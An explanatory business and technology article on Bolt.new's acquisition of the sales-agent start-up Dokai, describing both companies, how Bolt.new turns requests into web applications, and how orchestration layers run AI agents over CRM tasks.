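# Bolt.new's purchase of Dokai and its move into enterprise AI agents

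## What did Bolt.new buy, and who are the two companies?

Bolt.new is an online service that builds websites and applications from written requests. Two programmers founded the company behind it, StackBlitz, in San Francisco in 2017. In October 2026 Bolt.new bought Dokai, a San Francisco start-up whose AI agents did research and kept records for the sales teams of large companies. It was Bolt.new's first acquisition, and the companies did not disclose the terms.

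The fullest public account is Lagonsin (2026), *Bolt.new buys Dokai to bolster enterprise AI agents*, published on 12 October on ChannelLife, a news site for technology resellers. Bolt.new's blog summarises the deal in two sentences under the heading "Bolt.new makes its first acquisition: Dokai". Both accounts say that the Dokai team joins Bolt.new's AI and machine learning organisation and that the first new features should arrive in autumn 2026. Lagonsin adds that Bolt.new will build Dokai's technology into its own platform, so the purchase covers software as well as people.

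Eric Simons, the chief executive of Bolt.new, told the trade press that the company bought Dokai because large customers care whether an agent "does the work every day, inside the systems they already run", and the Dokai team had been doing that. His claim implies that Dokai had a working product with real users. This may well be true, but Lagonsin quotes only one person from each company and names no Dokai customer who could confirm it.

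### Four terms

Bolt.new is an AI app builder, a service that writes, runs and publishes software from a description in ordinary language. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, gives the example of a user who types "Build a CRM with user authentication and contact tracking". Bolt.new builds a working web application with a database, and the user asks for changes in the same way, such as a dark colour scheme or a link to a payment service. Anthropic's *AI-native development platform*, which lists Bolt.new among the products that run on the AI company's Claude models, also uses the label "AI app builder". Bolt.new's customers include product managers, entrepreneurs and marketers as well as developers, according to AI Engineer's *Bolt.new* (2025), the notes to a conference talk.

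The CRM in that example is a customer relationship management system, a database where a company records its customers, its prospects and the deals it hopes to close. Salesforce and HubSpot sell well-known ones. A salesperson logs a call with a prospect, a colleague reads the note before the next call, and a manager adds up the open deals to forecast the quarter's sales. A wrong entry, whether made by a person or by software, can therefore mislead people who had no part in making it.

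An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Fortune (2026) makes a similar distinction between "agentic" software, which takes actions on a computer, and a chatbot, which only replies. Suppose a salesperson wants to know how many people a prospective customer employs. A chatbot can give a number, which the salesperson then copies into the CRM. An agent can look up the company, open its record in the CRM, fill in the number, check that the entry saved, and move on to the next record. If the first website doesn't have the figure, the agent can try another. Bolt.new already works with agents in this sense, since its software writes, tests and corrects code. Dokai's agents differed by working in programs that the customer already owned.

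An orchestration layer is the software around one or more agents that splits a task into steps, assigns them, tracks progress and handles failures. It hardly matters for a single record, but a job covering two thousand records over a weekend needs software to divide up the list, track which companies are finished, try again when a page fails to load, and stop the run if the CRM begins to reject entries. According to Lagonsin, Dokai's layer let agents plan and finish such work without a person approving each action. Bolt.new expects the same software to help its own agents with longer and more complicated building jobs.

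### StackBlitz before and after Bolt.new

Eric Simons and Albert Pai, the founders of StackBlitz, grew up in Chicago and began programming together as teenagers. StackBlitz was their third company. In 2011 they launched ClassConnect, an education start-up that ran out of money. During that time, Simons secretly lived in AOL's Palo Alto offices for more than four months, until a security guard found him asleep. In 2013 they moved on to Thinkster, which taught programming online. According to Contrary Research, they noticed there that many beginners gave up before writing any code because setting up a computer for programming was too hard.

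Their answer, StackBlitz, put the programmer's editor in a browser tab, so there was nothing to install. Running whole applications in that tab instead of on a remote server was harder, and the technology for it, called WebContainers, took more than four years to build. By 2022 the service had 2 million monthly users, including engineers at Google, Cloudflare and Uber. Most users paid nothing, and before Bolt.new the company's annual recurring revenue (ARR), its current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate, stayed below $1 million.

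By late 2023, StackBlitz had a technology with millions of users but no good way to earn money from it. Simons and Pai tried adding a language model and built a prototype of Bolt.new in February 2024, but shelved it because the models of the time did not write code well enough. In June, Anthropic gave them early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first model that made the idea work. They committed to the product in July and released it in October 2024, a date Bolt.new (2025) confirms in its first-anniversary post.

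Bolt.new launched with a single tweet. Contrary Research reports that it added $60,000 of annual recurring revenue (ARR) on the first day and another $80,000 on the second, and that ARR reached $20 million within two months. The company had 15 staff at that point, according to the title of the conference talk on AI Engineer. By March 2025 ARR was $40 million. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives the same estimate for that month and counts more than 7 million users by December 2025. Sacra's profile covers events well into 2026 but has no newer revenue figure, so Bolt.new's revenue at the time of the Dokai deal is not publicly known.

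StackBlitz raised $7.9 million in a seed round in April 2022 and $22 million in a Series A, which Contrary Research dates to November 2024. The investment firms Emergence Capital and GV led a Series B of about $105 million in January 2025. The three rounds add up to roughly $135 million, which matches the total that StackBlitz had disclosed by December 2025, according to Sacra.

That total is usually reported alongside a $700 million valuation. Contrary Research attributes the figure to Simons, who said the company was worth that much at the Series B. Sacra cites Forbes, which used the same number in August 2025, but Forbes may also have got it from the company, so the two sources may not be independent. Contrary Research treats the valuation as post-money, meaning it includes the cash just invested. If that is right and all the money went into new shares, the new investors paid about $105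 million for about 15 percent of the company.

Contrary Research also divides the $700 million by the $40 million of ARR and arrives at a multiple of 17.5, against 9.6 for GitLab, a listed company that sells tools to programmers. The two numbers in that division come from different months, though. The investors agreed to their price in January, when ARR lay somewhere between the $20 million of December and the $40 million of March, so the multiple they accepted was higher than 17.5 and could have been close to 35. They were paying for growth. (Contrary has a stake in Replit, a competitor of Bolt.new, but its figures for StackBlitz match Sacra's closely.)

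This information was 21 months old when Bolt.new bought Dokai in October 2026. StackBlitz had raised enough to pay for a small company, but its January 2025 valuation is a poor guide to what its shares were worth at the time of the purchase. Dokai's owners would have needed a current value if they took part of their payment in shares.

### Dokai and its founders

Gerry Fernando Patia and Rio Atmadja founded Dokai in San Francisco. The start-up's original idea was to have AI learn to repeat office procedures after a person demonstrated them.

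Caddi, a Seattle start-up that GeekWire profiled when it announced its first $5 million of funding, has the same idea. It asks users to record their screens while they carry out a task and talk through it, then turns the recording into an automated procedure for jobs such as data entry, invoicing or registering a new customer. The person who knows the procedure does not have to write it down or program it. Whether Dokai also worked from screen recordings is not public.

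Dokai later gave up this general approach for a narrower product, an "AI go-to-market engineering platform" for enterprise sales teams. Go-to-market work means the sales and marketing tasks by which a company finds and wins customers. Dokai's agents researched prospects, sorted them into priority groups by likely value (account tiering), filled gaps in customer records with information from other sources (data enrichment), and kept the CRM up to date.

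Neither founder has publicly explained the change. A plausible guess is that Dokai switched because office procedures differ from company to company, so a tool that learns by demonstration starts almost from nothing with each new customer, while sales teams everywhere do similar research and keep similar records. The sales product was therefore Dokai's second attempt, and the experience Bolt.new says it wanted, of running agents inside enterprise software, may be fairly recent.

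More is known about Patia than about the company. Robinhood's *Hoodhacks VI* (2022), a post about an internal programming contest at the online brokerage, introduces Patia as an engineer on the Machine Learning Platform team, which built tools and infrastructure for the firm's applications. The education company DeepLearning.AI later published an interview with Patia in its series *Working AI*. The interview is undated, but its position on DeepLearning.AI's blog places it between 28 February and 23 March 2023. Patia described the Robinhood job as building the central machine learning systems that other teams relied on, including the data scientists who trained and deployed models. One of the main uses was catching fraud on the platform.

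According to the interview, before joining Robinhood, Patia came to the United States from Indonesia and studied computer science at California State Polytechnic University in Pomona. Employers showed little interest at first, and many smaller companies would not hire international students. Patia won several national hackathons and then got a first job at Facebook as a machine learning engineer. Patia's only formal training in machine learning was one online course.

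Patia's career has been in building systems for other engineers to use and has had little to do with sales. That background suits an orchestration layer rather well, since such a layer has to keep many automated steps running and recover when one fails. Patia also named natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, as a favourite field. In a statement about the sale quoted by Lagonsin, Patia said the start-up grew out of a conviction that people could direct everyday business processes in plain language, within large companies' own software. The interview predates the deal by about three and a half years, and it documents Patia's skills but not how well Dokai's product worked.

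For Atmadja there is no such account. Lagonsin names Atmadja as co-founder and gives no earlier career.

Web searches for Dokai turn up no company website, funding announcement, staff numbers or customer list, so almost everything known about the product comes from the announcement of its sale. (The searches do turn up Docket, also written DocketAI, which is a different company.) Dokai may still have had customers. A start-up that sells to a few large businesses can do without publicity, and some start-ups ask their customers to keep quiet.

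### What remains undisclosed

The price is unknown. StackBlitz is a private company, so it has no stock-market shareholders to whom it would have to report the purchase. The form of payment (cash, shares or a mixture) and the legal structure are also unknown. Bolt.new may have bought the whole company, including its contracts and debts, or only its software, with job offers for the staff.

Technology companies often buy a start-up mainly to employ its staff, and let the product lapse. This is called an acqui-hire, and Bolt.new's emphasis on the Dokai team's experience fits that description. But Bolt.new also plans to build Dokai's technology into its platform, which suggests that the deal was not an acqui-hire, or at least that the software had some value of its own. Lagonsin does not say whether the sales product will continue for anyone who was using it.

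It is also unclear how many people changed employers. Lagonsin writes that Patia and "the wider Dokai team" will join, but doesn't say how large that team is. The article refers to Dokai's co-founders coming into Bolt.new, but names only Patia among those joining. Atmadja may be part of the wider team. Neither founder's new title is public.

Dokai's revenue is also unknown, and it may matter more than the price in judging the purchase. If Dokai had steady income from large customers, Bolt.new bought a product that businesses had already tested and paid for. The purchase was much more speculative if Dokai had only a promising system and a few trial users, and the announcement fits either case.

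## How does Bolt.new turn a request into a working application?

Bolt.new publishes far more about its product than Dokai did about its agents. In its help centre, the company explains nearly every step from the first request to the live website and is fairly frank about where things go wrong.

Suppose a sales manager who cannot program wants a page of upcoming renewals at a software company. The page should show the team which customers' yearly contracts run out in the next 90 days, what each contract is worth and who looks after the customer.

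### From request to code

The manager types the request into a chat box and can start in Build Mode, where the agent begins writing code at once, or in Plan Mode. According to Bolt.new's guide, the agent in Plan Mode creates only the base structure of a new application, then proposes a plan that the manager can question or change. The agent can look up current documentation on the web, and in an existing project it can read the code and the database without altering either. The manager clicks "Implement this plan" to switch to Build Mode.

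Correcting a misunderstanding in the plan uses fewer tokens (the units of text by which Bolt.new meters its customers' use) than rewriting a finished page. For example, the agent might take the renewal date to be the last day of the contract, while the sales team works from the last day on which a customer can give notice, perhaps 60 days earlier.

In Build Mode, the agent writes the files for the page, the table of contracts and the filter by salesperson. It also creates a database to store the contracts. Bolt.new includes databases in every plan, and the manager doesn't have to configure a server. If the request mentions a login, the agent adds sign-up and login screens. To fill the table, the manager can export the contracts from the company's CRM as a CSV file, a plain-text spreadsheet, and attach it to the chat. The page then shows a copy of real customer records, which starts to go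 out of date as soon as a salesperson closes another deal.

### Running the program in a browser tab

The agent then has to run the code it has written. Many web applications have one part that runs in the visitor's browser and another that runs on a server, often using Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. StackBlitz's WebContainers let the server part run in the browser tab too.

A WebContainer is a small operating system that runs on WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers execute very fast. It keeps its files in a temporary file system in the computer's memory, according to StackBlitz's *WebContainer API is here*. If the agent needs a charting library, it runs npm, the usual package installer for Node.js, to download the library into that file system. The agent then starts the server.

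A server has to listen for requests, but browsers do not let a web page accept incoming connections. StackBlitz got around this with a simulated network, which it described in *Introducing WebContainers* (2021). The network uses a service worker, a background script in the browser that can intercept a page's requests. When the preview pane requests the renewals page, the service worker passes the request to the Node.js server in the same tab and returns the response. The page itself never crosses the internet, but the contracts still have to come from the database on a remote machine.

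Because the manager's laptop does the work, the company doesn't have to pay for a rented computer for everyone who has a project open. Sacra's *Bolt's browser-native cost advantage* concludes that running the language models is therefore Bolt.new's main variable cost. It contrasts Bolt.new with Lovable, a competing app builder that keeps more than 4,000 instances running on the hosting service Fly.io.

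The saving applies only to the development environment, though. The language models run in data centres, as do the databases and published sites that Bolt.new has added since its launch. Contrary Research is therefore only partly right to describe Bolt.new as working without remote servers or cloud infrastructure.

Relying on the customer's computer also has drawbacks. According to Bolt.new's troubleshooting guide, the WebContainer may fail to start or crash partway on a laptop with too little free memory, and some networks block the files it needs. Such blocking seems likely on a locked-down corporate network. The server code must also be in JavaScript, and Bolt.new does not support Python or PHP for it. If the manager's company calculates its renewal prices in Python, the agent cannot run that code inside the project and would have to call it over the network.

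How well WebContainers work also depends on the browser. They need memory that several parts of a page can use at once, and browsers allow this only on pages that restrict content from other sites. StackBlitz's *WebContainers Browser Support* says that in 2023 only Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome, offered a form of this isolation that let a project load images and scripts from any site. Node.js also uses Chrome's JavaScript engine and relies on some behavior that Safari's engine does not share.

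By August 2026 Bolt.new also supported Safari, using a workaround that hosts the preview remotely and regenerates it after each change, so the manager may briefly see an outdated page. In Safari, the project's code is read-only and there is no terminal for typing commands. Someone who only types requests will hardly notice these limits, but a programmer who wants to correct a line by hand has to switch browsers.

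### Finding and fixing errors

If the agent has not installed the chart library, the server stops and prints an error message. The agent reads the message, installs the library and tries again.

Bolt.new does not detect every error automatically, and an undetected one can turn the preview white. When this happens, the troubleshooting guide tells users to open the browser's console, a panel meant for programmers, and paste any error messages into the chat. A manager who chose the product to avoid programming may therefore still have to do some debugging. The guide adds that if asking Bolt.new to fix the preview doesn't work the first time, it probably won't work at all.

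The worst faults produce no error message. For example, a page that counts 90 days from the wrong date still loads normally but lists the wrong customers. Only someone who knows the contracts is likely to notice, so the manager would benefit from comparing a few rows with the CRM before publishing.

It is hard to say how often the agent's repairs succeed. Bolt.new released a second version about a year after its launch and promised "98% fewer error loops", which are runs of failed attempts to repair a fault, in its post *The vibe coding revolution enters its next phase*. The post does not explain how the company counted the loops. On its homepage, *Bolt AI builder*, the company instead promises "98% fewer errors", a much bigger claim. An outside reviewer was less enthusiastic in July 2026. Cawley (2026) wrote in *Bolt no-code review*, on the technology site TechRadar, that a single prompt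 can generate a web app "eventually". The manager can at least undo a bad repair, because Bolt.new saves a version of the project after every prompt.

### Publishing

When the page works, the manager clicks Publish. Bolt.new builds the project, turning the code into files that a browser can load. It then looks for the folder that holds those files and puts them online at an address ending in bolt.host. Publishing uses no tokens. The manager can keep the site private and admit only people with an email address at the company's domain.

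A project must be smaller than 100 megabytes. Bolt.new's hosting mostly serves pages that already exist as files. It can also host applications that build each page on a server when a visitor asks for it, if they use Next.js, a popular web framework. The agent has to rework those built with several other frameworks, such as SvelteKit and Remix.

The renewals page fits within these limits because its layout stays the same when the contracts change. When a salesperson opens the page, it fetches the current rows from the database. Server functions, which are small programs that run remotely, handle work that should not happen in a visitor's browser. Bolt.new suggests using them to take payments, send emails and call outside services. Passwords for other systems belong there too, because anyone who opens a web page can inspect the code loaded in their browser.

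### Standard, Max and Forge

In the first months of 2026, Bolt.new's customers chose a language model from a list of Anthropic's Claude models. The company then replaced the list with two agents, Standard and Max. Standard is faster and cheaper, is meant for everyday work, and is the only agent on the free plan. Max reasons for longer at each step and suits large projects whose parts depend on one another. Bolt.new says Max may make no noticeable difference on tasks that Standard already does well, which probably include building a page with one table.

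Bolt.new picks the model behind each agent and can change it without the customer having to do anything. The manager therefore doesn't need to follow model releases, but a company cannot assume that the same model wrote an application in June and its update in November.

In September 2026 Bolt.new added a third agent, Forge, which runs on open-source models such as GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. These models cost less to run, so Forge came with a larger monthly allowance. The company announced it as a research preview lasting until 14 October, though the help centre's index also describes how to get it on the Pro and Lite plans. Forge was not meant for the customers targeted by the Dokai purchase. Bolt.new left it out of the Teams and Enterprise plans, and Forge's terms let the company share prompts and code with partners who train models.

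Several people can work on the renewals page at once, but they share one chat, and the agent handles one prompt at a time to prevent conflicting changes. While it is busy, the others can add requests to a queue of up to 20, which the agent works through in order. They can rearrange or pause the queue.

A team can also save its own rules as skills, which are reusable instructions that the agent applies when a request matches their description. For example, if the sales team's rule about notice dates is saved as a skill in the workspace's library, a colleague who asks for a renewals report next month does not need to explain the rule again. According to Bolt.new, only an administrator can add a skill to a team workspace's library, but any member can add one to a single project.

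### Reusing a company's own components

A large company usually has a design system, which is an approved set of interface components and style rules in code. Without access to it, the agent creates its own buttons and tables. These may look right, but the company's engineers will probably rebuild them before adding the page to a real product.

Teams on a paid plan can give Bolt.new their design system by pointing it to code on GitHub, npm packages, documentation websites or uploaded files. Reading these sources typically takes 45 to 60 minutes, according to Bolt.new's *Add your design system*. Bolt.new then creates a catalogue of components that people can browse and that the agent consults whenever it builds an interface. The renewals page would then use the company's own table component, with its colours and spacing.

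Code repositories and packages are often the best sources, while a documentation website alone yields only a theme, without reusable components. The GitHub option accepts only public repositories, so a company that keeps its components private has to supply a password for its package registry or upload the files. If the registry is behind a firewall, the company has to upload the files or book a call with Bolt.new's staff. Setup will often be hardest for large companies, which have the most to gain from this feature.

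Bolt.new claims that the resulting file structure, import paths and naming match the company's production code exactly. It offers no test of this, and code written by a language model may not always match exactly. But a prototype can become a product without a perfect match. Engineers can take the code through GitHub, where an administrator decides which repositories Bolt.new's users may open. The enterprise version on Microsoft Marketplace runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and lets a company release applications through its existing process. Anthropic says engineers pull the code and deploy it "without rebuilding".

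According to Bolt.new, engineers still have to review the prototype, "wire it up to the backend" and release it. For the renewals page, the backend is the CRM that stores the contracts, and connecting the two may well take longer than building the page.

### What connectors can and cannot do

In early 2026 Bolt.new added connectors, which let its agent use other programs. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to software. Each connected program has an MCP server that offers actions, called tools, such as reading a page or creating a task. The agent chooses a tool, sends a request and uses the result.

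If the sales team keeps its renewal rules in Notion, a program for shared documents, the manager can ask the agent to read them and write code that follows them. The agent can also edit the Notion page, pull in tasks from the project tracker Linear, or create issues on GitHub. Bolt.new's *Connect to an MCP server* notes that all of a connector's tools are on by default, including any that delete things, and recommends reviewing the list. It also recommends switching off connectors that a project does not need, because each one gives the model more to process, which can slow the agent down and make its work worse.

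Bolt.new's *Introducing Connectors* lists eight built-in connectors: Notion, Linear, GitHub, Miro, Sentry, Context7, Granola and Jira. They serve people who plan and build software, and none connects to a CRM. If a CRM has a remote MCP server, the manager could add it as a custom connector by entering the server's address and a password or login.

Even then, the connector would help only during the build. Lovable, whose product has a similar feature, says such a connection is personal and isn't included in the published application. Bolt.new's guide is less explicit, but it describes connectors as tools the agent uses while chatting and says they are kept in each user's personal settings, so the same almost certainly applies. The manager's agent could read the CRM while building the page, but the finished page would have no link to it.

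To give the page its own connection to the CRM, the agent has to write a server function that fetches the current contracts and passes them to the page. The company supplies a key, which Bolt.new stores in the project's secrets settings. This was possible before Bolt.new bought Dokai, but each application needs its own function, and someone has to know which CRM field holds the true renewal date.

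### Building an application and doing the work

Bolt.new wants Dokai's technology for longer builds. According to Lagonsin, it also expects the technology to strengthen the links between the applications customers build and their CRMs and internal data.

Help with longer builds would address a weakness that Bolt.new admits. According to its troubleshooting advice, when the agent leaves out a feature or loses track partway, the most common cause is a single large request with many parts, and the remedy is to ask for less at a time. If the manager also wants a price calculator, an approval screen and a monthly report, the queue saves waiting, but the manager still has to work out the order, type the requests and check each result. A company cannot have its own software do this instead, because Bolt.new has no public interface that lets other programs control it.

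An orchestration layer could take over much of this, but Dokai built its layer for sales research, and code may be harder to divide. A list of two thousand prospects splits into two thousand separate jobs, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In the renewals application, the calculator, the approval screen and the report all use the same contracts, so a change to how the database stores them can break all three.

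With stronger links to the CRM, the page would use live records instead of the manager's exported spreadsheet, and the engineers might have less integration work to do. The page would be more useful, but it would still only display renewals, and someone on the sales team would have to act on them.

Dokai's agents did that kind of work. Once an agent has built a working renewals page, its job is finished. The page then runs as ordinary code, applying the same rule every time without a language model. An agent that handles the renewals has to repeat the work every Monday. It reads the contracts, looks up news about each customer, decides which ten need a call and records its choice in the CRM. Every run uses tokens, and the agent may choose differently given the same facts.

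The agent's mistakes in a CRM are also harder to catch than its mistakes in code. Code that does not run produces an error message, which the agent can use to correct itself, but a CRM stores a wrong headcount without any error. A faulty page can wait in the preview until somebody checks it, and the manager can restore yesterday's version. Bolt.new's version history does not cover the company's CRM, so a wrong entry stays there until a person finds it.

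Bolt.new has not made clear how far it plans to go into this kind of work. Lagonsin mentions planned "autonomous and multi-step agent functions" that connect directly to CRMs and internal databases. That could mean a builder that uses live company data while it writes an application, which would extend what Bolt.new already sells. It could also mean an agent that keeps working after the application is finished, which would put Bolt.new in the business Dokai was in.

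## What did Dokai's agents do, and how does orchestration work?

The four tasks of Dokai's sales agents (prospect research, account tiering, data enrichment and CRM updates) run together in practice as one long job.

Suppose a company that sells payroll software has a list of 200 businesses, or "accounts", that it wants as customers. For each account, an agent opens the CRM record, finds the business's website and confirms that it belongs to the right business, since many share a name. The agent looks up how many people the business employs and in which countries, reads recent news for signs of hiring, and finds out who runs the payroll. It then assigns the account to a tier. A manufacturer with 3,000 staff in six countries might go into the top tier, so that a salesperson calls within the week, while a bakery with 12 employees gets only a newsletter. Finally, the agent adds the missing facts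 and the tier to the record and creates a task for the salesperson.

That makes ten steps per account, and the later steps depend on the earlier ones. If the agent picks the wrong website, every fact it collects afterwards describes another business, and the manufacturer may end up with the newsletter. Tiering, unlike a headcount, is also a matter of judgement. Two experienced sales managers could put the same account in different tiers, so a company has to write down its own rules before it can check an agent's choices.

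Dokai designed its orchestration layer to let agents plan and complete this kind of work "without a person in the loop", according to Lagonsin. The article gives no figures for how many accounts the agents finished or how many they got wrong. The phrase could mean that the agents updated records overnight without asking and a sales manager reviewed the changes each morning, or that nobody reviewed them at all.

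Dokai has not published its architecture, but other builders of such systems have described theirs in detail, and the main parts are much the same.

### Learning a task from a demonstration

Dokai's first idea was to have software learn from demonstrations. The established alternative was robotic process automation (RPA), in which a specialist programs software to follow fixed rules, such as clicking a certain button and copying a certain field into a form.

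RPA can save a lot of work, but it is slow to set up and breaks easily. Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, interviewed managers at a hospital and a large business that had tried it. The business used RPA to process invoices, and eventually five people could do work that had taken 20. Setup took a year and cost $150,000 for the contract and $100,000 for consultants. The software was 60 percent accurate at first and needed another six months to reach 95 percent, and two employees had to monitor it continuously. At the hospital, quarterly updates to the medical records program and changes to insurers' websites kept breaking the automation. Neither organisation extended RPA to other work.

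Part of the trouble is that people leave things out when they describe their jobs. *ECLAIR* gives an example from Stanford Hospital, where billing staff know to set the end date of a patient's lapsed insurance to 1 January 1901 instead of deleting it, for the sake of auditors. A programmer would be unlikely to guess this rule, but a recording of someone at work can capture it if a patient with lapsed insurance comes up during the recording.

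In 2024, the Stanford group built ECLAIR, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to learn from such recordings. In one demonstration, a nurse ordered remote video monitoring for a patient while ECLAIR recorded the screen, clicks and keystrokes. The software picked out a screenshot for each action, and GPT-4 turned the sequence into a written procedure, which a person then edited. To repeat the task, GPT-4 used the procedure and the current screen to choose an action, such as a click at a particular spot. The software carried out the action and took a new screenshot. This repeated until GPT-4 determined that the order was complete. GPT-4 then compared its actions with the procedure. Because the procedure was in words, ECLAIR could continue even if a button had moved.

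ECLAIR was much better at writing procedures than at following them. In tests on 30 web tasks, a human judge found 93 percent of its procedures good enough to complete the task. When the model had a written procedure to follow, it suggested the right next action 92 percent of the time but finished only 40 percent of the tasks. The researchers had picked tasks that an earlier GPT-4 agent had failed. Most of the gap between those two rates comes from small errors compounding over a task. The tasks averaged about nine steps, and a 92 percent chance of success at each of nine steps gives about a 47 percent chance of finishing. The model also struggled to locate elements on the page. For example, it might correctly suggest clicking the profile button but fail to find it.

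Salesforce, the CRM company, tried to remove this weakness by not using a language model to click. *GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GUI Process Automation, that records a task once and then replays it. For each click, the system stores the target and the things around it, for example a checkbox next to the word "Edit". A language model then labels the steps and marks the values that will change from run to run, such as a customer's name. After that, the replay uses only small programs on the user's own computer.

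On replay, GPA first looks for elements that resemble the recorded target. If it finds five identical checkboxes, it uses their neighbours to tell them apart. It tries many possible positions for the target, allowing for a window that has been stretched or shrunk, and scores each one by how well the surrounding text and icons match the recorded layout. It calculates its confidence by multiplying how well the best position explains the screen by how closely the leading guesses agree. GPA clicks only if both numbers are high. Otherwise it waits a second and looks again, and after a set number of attempts it stops and reports a failure.

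In a pilot with 16 desktop tasks, including calendar entries, expense claims and forms in business software, GPA succeeded every time and took 34 seconds on average. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, given a written version of the same recordings, succeeded 89 percent of the time and took 329 seconds. Salesforce, which built GPA, also chose the tasks, and they suited a system that repeats recorded actions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that GPA cannot reason, so it can use a pop-up calendar only to pick the same date as in the recording. It could copy a headcount into the payroll company's CRM, but it could not decide which tier an account belongs in.

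Other systems keep the language model and use the recording as a guide. *Syll* (2026) describes an agent that sees the previous, current and next recorded steps together. The agent moves on, waits or repairs the run depending on what the screen shows.

AI companies now offer teaching an agent by demonstration as a standard feature. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* announced that users of Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work, can show it a task such as filing an expense report and receive a skill they can inspect and edit. According to OpenAI's documentation, the skill covers when to use it, what inputs it needs and how to verify the result. Anthropic has a similar feature for Claude that also records the user's voice, and the user reviews the skill before saving it. A start-up that sold only this would now be competing with the AI laboratories. That competition may have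 led Dokai to change course, but the date of the change isn't public, so it could have happened before these features were released.

### Inside an orchestration layer

A demonstration shows an agent how to do one account. The orchestration layer has to get it through all 200.

A planner first breaks the job into steps and puts them in order. The planner can be a language model or a sequence that a programmer wrote in advance. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Brazil that mixes the two to collect patients' breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website. The system follows a fixed sequence to read the list of patients, open the browser and process each patient in turn, but the agent chooses its own clicks while processing each patient.

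The model only produces text, so it acts through tools, as Bolt.new's agent does with connectors. To record the manufacturer's size, the model writes a request to use an "update account" tool with the account number and the figure 3,000, and ordinary software makes the change.

A tool can also perform a delicate step instead of the model. In the Brazilian system, the agent opens a report, and a tool written in ordinary code checks that it is the right kind of document and saves it. The instructions forbid the agent to extract the report in any other way, partly because its general-purpose method was slow and used too many tokens.

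The layer also has to store the state of the job, because a language model retains nothing between calls and the software has to resend whatever it needs. If the run crashes at account 120, the stored state shows that 119 are finished. Without it, a restart could create duplicate tasks for the same salespeople. Schulz and colleagues keep a history of every report collected. They also tell the agent to list a patient's reports first and then process each exactly once, since agents that choose their own steps can get stuck repeating them. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes another agent that learns from recordings, divides each task into named subtasks and shows the agent its progress and the recorded steps of the current subtask.

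Permissions limit the damage when the model is wrong. The payroll company might let the agent change headcounts and tiers but not delete accounts or edit prices. Enforcing these limits in the CRM or the layer is safer than putting them in the model's instructions, because a model that fails to follow an instruction still can't use access it doesn't have. OpenAI's *How AI-native companies turn workflows into operating capability* (2026) recommends writing a job description for each agent. The description should cover what starts the work, the expected outcome, the tools and permissions, the evidence the agent must produce, and the points where it must stop for a person.

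The next step is to check the results, and the easiest checks cover only their form. The Brazilian layer accepts a result only if it contains the patient's identifier, the number of reports downloaded and a list of any that were unavailable. A similar check in the payroll example would reject "about three thousand" as a headcount, but it would accept 30,000 in place of 3,000. Catching that error requires checking the content, for instance by comparing the figure with a second source. Software can also use a language model to check the work, though past results have been mixed. Wornow and colleagues found that GPT-4 was fairly good at telling whether a click had worked, but it recognised only 36 percent of the screens that were ready for the next action.

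If a check fails, the layer can try again. This works well for temporary faults, such as a page that loads slowly. The Brazilian system also switches to a backup model when the main one is unavailable. Retries need more care when the agent is changing something. The CRM may have created the salesperson's task even though the confirmation was lost, and a second attempt would then create a duplicate. To avoid this, the layer should look for the task before trying again.

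When the retries run out, the layer should queue the account for a person, record the reason, and carry on with the remaining accounts. Wornow and colleagues suggest also passing control to a person at marked points in the written procedure and for any action on a list of sensitive ones. Dokai's layer probably had some way to hand over accounts, despite the phrase "without a person in the loop", because an agent that can neither finish an account nor hand it over has to skip it or guess.

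Finally, the layer keeps a log of every request and result. A sales manager who notices a strange headcount can use the log to find the web page the number came from. Logs also help engineers diagnose errors. When Schulz and colleagues tested a conventional program alongside their agent, the program sometimes saved the wrong thing. They first suspected the size of the browser window, but the logs showed that the program was picking the largest frame on the page, which wasn't always the report.

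### Fixed steps or a plan made by the model

The payroll company could have a programmer code all ten steps, using a language model only for steps that need one, such as reading a website. Or it could give an agent the goal and the tools and let the model plan the steps. If a business's website gives no headcount, a fixed workflow leaves the field blank unless the programmer foresaw the problem, while a planning agent might check the annual report. But the agent might also skip the step that confirms the business's identity, or spend an hour researching the bakery.

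Schulz and colleagues compared their agent with the conventional program on the same patients, in two rounds a week apart.

| | Conventional program | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which reports to collect | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| Reports missed, first round | 0 | 5 |
| Reports missed, second round | 0 | 0 |

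The agent was slower, more expensive and slightly less accurate, and its behavior varied between runs. But the laboratory's website did not change during the trial, so the trial did not test the agent's supposed advantage in coping with change. The agent also used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. One published figure looks wrong, because the paper states that the agent collected every report for every registered patient, which seems inconsistent with the five it missed.

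The result supports using both ordinary code and a model for sales research. The payroll company has one CRM, whose fields rarely change, so ordinary code can write to it. The 200 prospects have 200 different websites, and nobody would write a separate program to read each one, so reading them needs a model.

Salesforce AI Research's *From One Demo to Reliable Automation* recommends a similar division, with "intelligent orchestration at the top and deterministic execution at the bottom". In its example, someone asks an assistant in Slack to arrange a meeting. The assistant chooses a recorded workflow and supplies the names, date and time. GPA then does the clicking.

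A model can also write the fixed steps itself. *AutoRPA* (2026) describes an agent that first works through a task by trial and error, and a second component that turns the successful actions into a reusable script. The script finds buttons by description rather than position and can check that each action had the intended effect. Most of the model's reasoning happens at the start, so later runs take little computing power.

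Bolt.new's agent already does something like this when it writes an application that runs without a language model. With Dokai's technology, Bolt.new's agent might watch how another agent handles a sales task and write ordinary code for the steps that never change. Neither company has said it plans to do this.

### One agent or several

A single agent working through all 200 accounts in order would take about eleven and a half hours at the Brazilian agent's pace of 207 seconds per account. Old material would also build up in the model's context unless the layer cleared it out, and a fact about one business could end up in another's record. Using a separate agent for each account avoids this mixing and lets the agents work at the same time.

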